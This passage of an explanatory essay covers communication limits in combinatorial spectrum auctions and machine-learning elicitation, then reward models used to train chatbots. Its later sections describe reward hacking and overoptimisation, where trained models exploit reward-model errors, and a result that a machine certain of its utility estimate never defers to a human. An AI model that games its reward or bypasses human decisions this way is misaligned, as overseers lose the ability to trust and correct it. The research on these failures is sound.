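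An example with four licences, A, B, C and D, shows why. Suppose both bidders value any single licence at 0 and any three or four at 1. A bidder can value each of the six pairs at either 0 or 1, independently of the others, so each bidder has 2^6 = 64 possible valuations.

1. Every valuation v has an opposite, v*, which values a pair at 1 exactly when v values the other two licences at 0. If the first bidder has v and the second has v*, every allocation has a total value of 1.
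2. Take two different valuations, v and w. They must disagree about some pair, say AB, which v values at 1 and w at 0. Then w* values CD at 1. If the first bidder has v and the second has w*, giving them AB and CD achieves a total of 2.
3. Suppose the bidders send the same messages when they have v and v* as when they have w and w*. As in the proof about instant-runoff voting, they would then send these messages in the mixed cases too, with v and w* or with w and v*. The auctioneer would choose the same allocation in both.
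4. Any allocation worth 2 with v and w* is worth 0 with w and v*, where giving everything to one bidder would achieve 1. So the auctioneer gets at least one of the mixed cases wrong.

The 64 valuations must therefore lead to 64 different conversations, so the longest must have at least six bits. One bidder could describe all her pairs in six bits, so clever questions can't make the longest conversation any shorter than a full description. With more licences, the same argument applies to the bundles containing half of them.

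| Licences | Bits to write down an allocation | Bits to find the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | at least 6 |
| 20 | 20 | at least 184,756 |
| 40 | 40 | at least 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 98 | 98 | at least 2.5 × 10^28 |

Nisan and Segal calculate that sending the bits for 40 licences would take 164 years of continuous typing. For 20 licences it would take less than two hours, so the harder part would be working out what to type. A bidder who needed ten seconds to judge each of the 184,756 bundles would need three weeks.

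The difficulty comes from combining two bidders' preferences. If there were only one bidder, the auctioneer could give her everything without asking questions. With two, whether the first bidder's value for AB matters depends on the second's value for CD, much as Zoe's comparison of A with C mattered only because of what the other voters had said.

Even an adviser who knew both valuations would need this many bits to prove to an outsider that an allocation was efficient. Nisan and Segal show that any such proof reveals prices at which every bidder likes her own bundle at least as much as any other, and the seller couldn't earn more from a different allocation. In general, the prices differ between bidders, and a bundle's price isn't the sum of its licences' prices. If values can be any real numbers, the proof may need a separate price for each of the 2^m − 1 bundles, which is as much information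 as one bidder's whole valuation. The theorem assumes that the bidders are truthful, so none of this depends on anyone lying.

### Settling for less than the best

With two bidders, the auctioneer still needs at least C(m, m/2) bits even if she only wants to guarantee more than half of the best possible total. In the four-licence example, the best total is 2 when the bidders have v and w*, and all totals are whole numbers, so she would have to achieve 2. The rest of the argument is the same. She can easily guarantee half by selling all the licences as one bundle to whichever bidder values it more.

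With N bidders, selling all m licences as one bundle guarantees 1/N of the best total value. Nisan and Segal prove that any better guarantee takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with m/N². This bound is weak for auctions of a realistic size, and for ten bidders and 98 licences it is less than one bit. But the two-bidder bound still applies, because a guarantee for ten bidders must also hold when eight of them want nothing. Guaranteeing more than half of the best total therefore takes at least 2.5 × 10^28 bits. Simple methods can guarantee about 1/√m, or 10% for 98 licences. Neither bound shows whether guarantees between 10% and 50% are practical.

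### When prices are enough

The auctioneer can do much better if she knows something about the bidders' values in advance. The table gives Nisan and Segal's results for three kinds of restriction on those values.

| What she knows | Finding the best allocation | Getting close |
|---|---|---|
| Each licence adds less value the more a bidder already has | still exponential | half of the best total is easy, but more than 1 − 1/(2m) is exponential |
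| The licences are identical | at least m numbers | any fixed percentage of error takes only about log m bits |
| The licences are gross substitutes | one price per licence is enough | a modest number of questions for any accuracy |

In the first case, the auctioneer can guarantee half the value of the best allocation by offering the licences one at a time and giving each to the bidder for whom it adds the most value. But guaranteeing more than 97.5% of that value with 20 licences would take at least 184,755 bits of communication.

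Gross substitutes are a stricter case of the first row. A bidder satisfies the condition if a rise in the price of some licences never makes her give up a licence whose price hasn't changed. The start-up satisfies it, but the train operator doesn't, because a higher price for East could make her give up West as well.

If all bidders satisfy the condition, the auctioneer can find the right prices by trial and error. She announces a price for each licence, each bidder names the bundle she would most like to buy, and the auctioneer raises the price of every licence that more than one bidder wants. Suppose one carrier values East at 10, West at 8 and both at 14.5, and another values them at 9, 4 and 11.5. Prices start at 0 and go up in steps of 1:

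| Price of East | Price of West | First carrier wants | Second carrier wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | both | both |
| 3 to 6 | 3 | both | East |
| 7 | 3 | West | East |

The carriers now want different licences, and the total value is 8 + 9 = 17, the highest possible. While the price of East was rising, the first carrier never stopped wanting West. Without that property, raising the price of one licence could leave another with no willing buyer.

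Every round except the last raises at least one price, so the number of rounds is at most the number of licences times the number of price steps. This limit doesn't depend on the number of bundles. Smaller steps make the result more accurate but take more rounds. Nisan and Segal also describe a faster method, based on linear programming, in which the number of questions grows only moderately with each extra digit of accuracy.

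No separate prices for East and West can give the train operator both licences. Each licence must cost at least 20 to deter the start-up, but the train operator will pay at most 30 for the pair. If the auctioneer raises the prices step by step, the train operator drops out once the pair costs more than 30, and the start-up wins one licence. The total value is then 20 instead of 30. Spectrum auctions can easily have this problem because networks often gain from covering neighbouring areas.

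### The combinatorial clock auction

Canada used a format that starts with rising prices and then takes bids on packages, as auctioneers usually call bundles. DotEcon, a consultancy, recommended the same format, the combinatorial clock auction, to the Irish regulator. It has three steps:

1. In the clock rounds, the auctioneer announces prices and each bidder says how many licences of each kind she wants. Prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply.
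2. When no licence is over-demanded, bidders have one supplementary round in which they can raise their earlier bids and bid on other packages.
3. A computer finds the combination of bids with the highest total, accepting at most one bid from each bidder and never splitting a package.

The train operator can now bid 30 for both licences without the risk of winning only one. The rules also limit supplementary bids, to keep them consistent with the clock rounds. If a bidder chose one package when another cost $5 million more, her later bid for the second can't exceed her bid for the first by more than $5 million.

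Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019) report in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* that ten countries used the format between 2012 and 2014 and raised about $20 billion. The format appeals partly because each clock answer contains so much information. A bidder who names her favourite bundle at the current prices implies that it is a better deal than every other bundle, which settles 2^98 − 1 comparisons at once if there are 98 licences. But to answer correctly, she has to find the best of all those bundles herself.

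Actual bidders considered very few packages, or at least bid on very few in the supplementary round:

| Auction | Packages open to a large bidder | Supplementary bids |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2013 | 750 | Telefónica 11, Vodafone 94 |
| Austria, 2013 | 12,810 | about 4,000 from three bidders |
| Canada, 2014 | 3.7 × 10^17 | Rogers 12, Bell 543, Telus 547 |

In the British clock rounds, the seven bidders chose an average of only 7.7 different packages each over 52 rounds. In Canada, according to Brero and colleagues, the rules allowed 500 supplementary bids and several bidders reached the limit. (The higher totals for Bell and Telus presumably include clock bids that they raised.)

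The computer treats a package without a bid as worth nothing to the bidder, so missing bids can lead to a worse allocation. But a short list of bids isn't necessarily a mistake. Rogers made only 12 supplementary bids but accounted for 62% of the revenue, and it may simply have known what it wanted. The companies keep their true values secret, so the published bids don't show how much the missing bids worsened the allocation.

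### Which packages people choose

Experimenters can measure the loss in a laboratory, because they assign each participant a value for every package. Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2012), in *On the impact of package selection in combinatorial auctions*, compared three formats:

- a combinatorial clock auction
- an auction that calculates prices for individual licences from the current package bids
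- hierarchical package bidding, in which the auctioneer decides in advance which packages people can bid on

The third format was the first combinatorial format that the US Federal Communications Commission used to sell spectrum. Its packages fit inside one another like districts within regions, so the auctioneer can work out the winners very quickly, as *Hierarchical Package Bidding*, by Jacob, Scheffel and colleagues, explains. But bidders may want packages that aren't in the hierarchy.

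Scheffel and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had influenced the Commission's choice of format, and added cases in which licences were worth more when combined with particular neighbouring ones. In all three formats, most bidders picked a few packages early and kept to them. This caused more inefficiency than their bidding strategies or the auction rules did. The clock auction was highly efficient throughout and had advantages when the auctioneer's hierarchy didn't suit the bidders.

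Brero and colleagues put the efficiency losses at 4% to 11% in this experiment and another by Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf. In the second experiment, four bidders competed for 24 blocks in four frequency bands and could bid on up to 2,400 packages each. They made an average of 8.3 supplementary bids, and the 16 auctions achieved 89.3% of the best possible total value. An older format, which sells all the licences at the same time but takes separate bids on each, achieved 98.5%.

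Researchers later reran these auctions on a computer. When simulated bidders answered every clock round correctly and then bid their true values on 50 more packages, efficiency was over 99%. So a bidder may need to consider only a small share of the 2,400 packages if she chooses them well. But when the simulation kept the participants' real clock answers, efficiency was 95%, even with bids on every package. Those answers were inconsistent with the participants' values, and the limits on supplementary bids then kept them from bidding the packages' full value. At least in that format, the rules could reduce efficiency as much as the choice of packages could.

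### Letting a program choose the questions

If bidders are bad at choosing packages, a program might choose better. Brero and colleagues designed an auction that asks for the value of one bundle at a time:

1. Each bidder gives her values for a few bundles.
2. For each bidder, the program uses these answers to predict her value for every other bundle.
3. It finds the allocation with the highest predicted total and asks each bidder for the true value of the bundle she would get.
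4. It adds the answers to its data and repeats the process until it reaches a limit, such as 500 questions per bidder.

If a bidder values East at 1 and both licences at 10, for example, the simplest version predicts 9 for West. That version can only add up values, so Brero and colleagues preferred one that also allows interactions between pairs of licences. With 98 licences there are 4,753 pairs. The program uses its predictions only to choose questions, and the final allocation depends on the values the bidders reported.

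The largest test had 98 licences and ten simulated bidders. With 500 questions, the program reached 96.4% efficiency, compared with 94.2% for the combinatorial clock auction. In a smaller market where interactions between pairs fully explained the values, it reached 100% with 100 questions. In another, where the interactions were more complicated, the clock auction did slightly better.

A company may find it very hard to give exact values for hundreds of bundles. In *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023) therefore ask bidders what they would buy at given prices, as an ordinary clock auction does. They train a neural network to predict each bidder's purchases, correcting it whenever its prediction differs from the bidder's answer. The program then searches for prices at which the networks predict that demand will match supply, raising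 the price of each licence with too much predicted demand and lowering the price of each with too little. It asks the bidders about those prices next.

They tested both methods on 100 simulated auctions in each of four markets, with at most 100 clock rounds and no supplementary bids:

| Market | Clock auction | With machine learning | Markets cleared, clock auction | Markets cleared, machine learning |
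|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 90.40% | 98.23% | 3% | 56% |
| LSVM | 82.56% | 91.64% | 0% | 26% |
| SRVM | 99.63% | 99.59% | 8% | 13% |
| MRVM (98 licences) | 92.44% | 93.04% | 0% | 0% |

The gain in the 98-licence market is small, and no set of prices for individual licences can clear that market. Even so, the ordinary clock auction needed up to 138 additional values from each bidder to achieve the same gain. The winning bids in Canada's 2014 auction totalled $9.13 billion, so if they roughly reflected the bidders' values, a gain of 0.6 percentage points would be worth around $55 million.

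Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of question in *Prices, Bids, Values*. They report that their auction needed up to 58% fewer questions than the best previous machine-learning auction, with an efficiency loss up to ten times smaller.

### Language models as go-betweens

Bidders might find it easier to describe what they want in words. A company that says it needs continuous coverage along the coast has told the auctioneer something about a huge number of bundles. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) use a language model as a proxy that talks with the bidder and answers the auction's questions for her. They combine it with an established method for learning which bundles a bidder values. In a test environment built for conversations in ordinary language, their best design found nearly efficient allocations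 with a fifth of the questions that the established method needed.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to students choosing courses. The paper reports better allocations and less mental effort for participants, but expects careful study before anyone uses such a mechanism. That caution seems right, because a proxy that misunderstands one sentence could give wrong answers about thousands of bundles, and the student or company might never see those answers.

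Nisan and Segal's bound applies to messages in English as much as to any other code. A language model can reduce the number of questions a bidder must answer only if the bidder's values follow patterns that can be conveyed by a short description combined with information already in the model.

### Why simulated auctions do so well

A program that gets 96% of the best total with 500 questions doesn't contradict the theorem that any guarantee above half requires 2.5 × 10^28 bits. The 96% is an average over the simulated markets, while a guarantee has to hold for every possible valuation. Brero and colleagues accept that their auction can't offer a useful guarantee.

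The valuations in the proof have no pattern. A bidder might value a set of 49 licences at 1, but at 0 if a single licence were swapped for another, and her other answers would not help predict this. With 98 licences, storing one such valuation would take about 20,000 twenty-terabyte drives for every person alive. Nobody could load it into a simulator or find the best allocation to compare the auction's result with. Every simulated bidder in a market of that size must therefore have values that a fairly short program can calculate. Machine learning works well if it can learn the patterns in those values.

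Nisan and Segal also prove that for some probability distributions over valuations, doing better on average than selling all the items as one bundle takes exponentially many bits. They don't claim these distributions are realistic, and they suggest anyone proposing an auction should say which kinds of preferences it works for.

Carriers' values surely have some pattern, since population, existing masts and neighbouring coverage affect the value of many bundles in similar ways. It is less clear that carriers answer questions as simulated bidders do. Soumalias and colleagues assume that every bidder truthfully names her best bundle in each round, but the laboratory participants often didn't. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) makes much the same assumption about Canada's 2023 auction of 3800 MHz licences, and finds that it predicts the outcome well. This is encouraging for auctions in which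 bidders answer questions about prices, but it doesn't show that the outcome was efficient.

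## Reward models, which score answers that nobody compared

Auction software can learn what bidders want from a few hundred answers and predict the rest. Companies that train chatbots rely on the same kind of prediction, but over far more alternatives, because a chatbot can write almost any text. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine's designers can't list every possible world and give each one a value, because anything much more complicated than noughts and crosses has too many states and sequences of states to list. He concluded that they have to give the machine a formula or rule for calculating those values instead.

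Lookup tables can handle more than noughts and crosses, since chess programs already use them for more than 400 trillion endgame positions. But no table could hold every possible world, so Bostrom's conclusion is still right.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe would waste an enormous amount of space and give little or no guidance in new situations. The first objection applies to a complete list, which would cover every new situation but would be impossible to store. The second applies to a list short enough to store, which would leave out nearly every choice that came up later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that any practical representation of preferences has to be compact, as reward functions usually are.

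A compact rule solves the storage problem, but a short list of observations doesn't determine which rule is right. In their example, someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains this by giving apples a higher value than oranges. Another gives a value of one to exactly that sequence and zero to every other. Both fit these purchases, but they make very different predictions about the person's next trip to the shop.

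### From pairs of answers to scores

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, texts of 100 tokens (roughly 75 English words). Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10^100 sensible texts.

A reward model is a program that gives a score to any answer to a given prompt. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual way to build and use one:

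1. A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. People, called labellers, say which answer in each pair is better.
3. Engineers fit the reward model's scores to these judgments.
4. They then train the language model to write answers that get higher scores.

The third step normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into a probability:

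P(a labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.3, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. The model's error for that pair is −ln 0.77, or 0.26, if she prefers A, and −ln 0.23, or 1.46, if she prefers B. Fitting adjusts the model to reduce the total error over all the pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities and errors unchanged.

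Reward models learn from very few judgments compared with the number of possible texts. *OpenReward* (2025) reports training a reward model on 27,000 examples to score long answers that require specialist knowledge. Wolf and colleagues collected judgments on 1,000 prompts at a time. Even a billion comparisons would involve at most two billion of the 10^470 texts. The smallest reward model in Wolf and colleagues' experiments has about 70 million parameters, which fit in 140 megabytes at two bytes each. That is far more than the 20 numbers in the formula for health states, but an ordinary phone could store it.

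### What a score leaves out

A reward model gives every text a number, so its ranking is complete, meaning that for any two texts, either one scores higher or they tie. The ranking is also transitive, so it can't match labellers whose judgments form a circle.

The model also scores arguments that no labeller has considered, as well as random strings of tokens. Suppose it gives 2.1 to one unfamiliar legal argument and 1.9 to another. Someone who read both might agree with this ranking, reject it, or find that she couldn't compare them. The scores don't show which, so having a complete set of scores is very different from having preferences that a person would endorse.

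Reward models make mistakes even about familiar material. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a study in which a reward model ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly when both prompts and answers resembled its training data. Random guessing would rank 50% correctly. Some errors may come from disagreement between labellers, which no single score can reproduce. Others come from misleading patterns in the data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

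### Labellers who have to choose

The data can also hide gaps in the labellers' preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that labellers generally have to pick one of the two answers and can't reply that the answers are incomparable.

Suppose a labeller cares about accuracy and kindness but has no fixed exchange rate between them. One answer is two points better than another on accuracy and one point worse on kindness. Benavoli and colleagues assume that such a labeller uses slightly different weights for each choice. She picks the more accurate answer whenever her weight on accuracy is above one-third. If that weight averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks it about 75% of the time.

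A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many such choices would put the accurate answer about 1.1 points ahead. The same result would occur if three-quarters of labellers firmly preferred that answer and the rest firmly preferred the other, or if everyone slightly preferred the accurate answer but sometimes made mistakes. An "equally good" button wouldn't solve the problem, because this labeller has a gap in her preferences rather than a tie.

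Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices can have a more serious effect when a machine can act immediately, do nothing or let a human decide: the machine never lets the human decide. It treats a person's wavering between incomparable options as mistakes. If it also treats its estimate of her utility as certain, it calculates that letting her decide would lower expected utility, because she might reject the option it ranks highest.

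They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy comparisons. When it kept only its best estimate of the human's utility, it never deferred to her. The simulated humans had complete preferences and made random errors, so the simulations support the claim about uncertainty but don't test the effect of forced choices.

They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and having the machine learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never worse than the alternatives. But several functions are harder to estimate than one, so they expect the machine to defer more often.

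Benavoli and colleagues call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start". The proof doesn't fully support that claim, because it concerns a machine that calculates whether to defer, whereas engineers normally use a reward model to train a chatbot's answers. But forced choices discard information in either case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, so some labellers would probably give the missing answer if it were offered.

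### When training changes the sample

Nobody will ever see most of the 10^470 texts, so it may not matter if the reward model is wrong about them. This is the argument that preferences only have to settle the choices that arise. But to use it, the elicitor needs a representative sample of those choices, as she does for Kalai's guarantee.

At first, the condition holds for a reward model, because the labellers judge answers written by the language model that the engineers are about to train. But training changes the answers the language model writes, favouring those with high scores. Some of these answers are good, and others score highly because the reward model is wrong about them.

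A simple example shows how quickly the errors can take over. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers from the original model is worthless but gets the highest score, and the reward model ranks all the others correctly. In a test on random pairs, it would be wrong about only 0.2% of them. Now suppose someone generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers generated | Chance of keeping a worthless one |
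|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The relevant comparisons are still a tiny share of all pairs, but nobody can identify them in advance, because they depend on which mistakes the reward model makes and which of those the language model learns to exploit during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the trained language model's answers.

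Researchers call the result overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues published the standard early work in 2023. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that they found the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Experiments of this kind measure the true reward with a much larger reward model instead of human judges. The survey also reports similar deterioration with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the paired judgments without a separate reward model.

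More recent experiments show the same pattern with other kinds of score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained on medical questions and rewarded using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. Its true score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600. Meanwhile the score it was trained on kept rising, to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar test on science questions, the true score fell by 22 points from its peak. These rewards didn't come from a model fitted to comparisons, so the problem isn't specific to Bradley-Terry scores.

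Reward models can also score unfamiliar answers less accurately, even when nobody has optimised those answers for a high score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* distinguishes unfamiliar answers, questions and subjects, and concludes that existing reward models generalise poorly. Answers differ in style between language models, with Llama models tending to write fewer, more structured reasoning steps and Qwen models tending to write longer answers. One study the paper cites found that the implicit reward models produced by DPO lost up to 7% in accuracy on answers from a different language model. This loss seems modest, and it would probably be larger under strong optimisation, because the other model hadn't been trained to exploit the scores.

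*OpenReward* did substantially better than other reward models on kinds of test it hadn't been trained for, partly because it looks up outside evidence before judging an answer. That evidence should help it spot false claims, but it won't show how a person would trade accuracy against kindness.

### Asking again during training

An obvious remedy when training produces unfamiliar answers is to ask labellers about those answers too. Wolf and colleagues tested this with four rounds of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training a language model. Each round used 1,000 prompts, with new answers from the latest version of the language model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the labellers, and much smaller reward models, with about 70 million or 160 million parameters, were trained to predict its preferences. The researchers ran most versions of the experiment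 eight times.

Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, and the language model's true score rose. For most versions, the gains became smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in all of them. Several choices affected the results:

- Fitting each new reward model to all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample.
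- Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable, but it limited how far training could go.
- Continuing from a later version often failed to undo overoptimisation from an earlier round.

So a few thousand well-timed comparisons can help a lot, even though they cover almost none of the possible texts. This partly supports the argument from relevance, since the elicitor can watch the model during training to see which choices arise. But the experiment was easier than real elicitation. The simulated labeller had a complete ranking and could answer every question, whereas people get tired, disagree and sometimes have no preference to report.

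### Staying close to the original model

Another approach is to stop the language model from moving too far from the answers that labellers judged. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = score − β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

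If training continues until it reaches the highest possible average reward, each point by which one answer outscores another multiplies its odds relative to that answer by e^(1/β). Suppose the original model writes a worthless answer once in 1,000 times, and this answer scores one point higher than the others, which all score the same. The trained model then writes it 0.3% of the time with β at 1, 13% with β at 0.2, and 96% with β at 0.1.

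With a β of 1, the penalty would keep the rare answer just as rare if it were brilliant instead of worthless. *PIRA* (2025) similarly argues that such limits often prevent the model from learning as much as it could. The best β therefore depends on how often unusual answers with high scores are really good, which the original comparisons can't show.

Wolf and colleagues used a β of 0.0001, so an answer that training has made a million times more likely loses only 0.0014 points. Their results therefore show the effect of fresh comparisons when almost nothing else restrains the model, but give little evidence of how well a stronger penalty would work.

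### Scores with a margin of doubt

A single score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One way to address this is to fit several reward models and use their average or lowest score. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but if they have all learned to reward apologies, even the lowest score for an apologetic answer will be too high. *PIRA* describes this protection as partial. It also says that methods that estimate uncertainty are often complex and hard to apply, though it is recommending its own simpler method.

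*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers before picking the best of several. The penalty comes from a separate model trained only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The paper also tests the method on harder maths problems and varied reasoning tasks, to see how well it works on unfamiliar material. In theory, the method is safe if the penalty is small for typical answers and large enough for unusual ones that their adjusted scores never exceed their true value. It still needs a reliable way to recognise unusual answers, and it may reject good ones as well as bad ones.

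A designer could also replace each score with a range, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention as a way to represent incomplete preferences. The model would then rank one answer above another only if the first answer's whole range lay above the second's. The ranking would no longer be complete, but the elicitor could use the unranked pairs to decide what to ask next. More comparisons should narrow a range that is wide for lack of data, but they won't rank a pair that the labeller herself can't compare. Benavoli and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty about her preferences separately from gaps in them.
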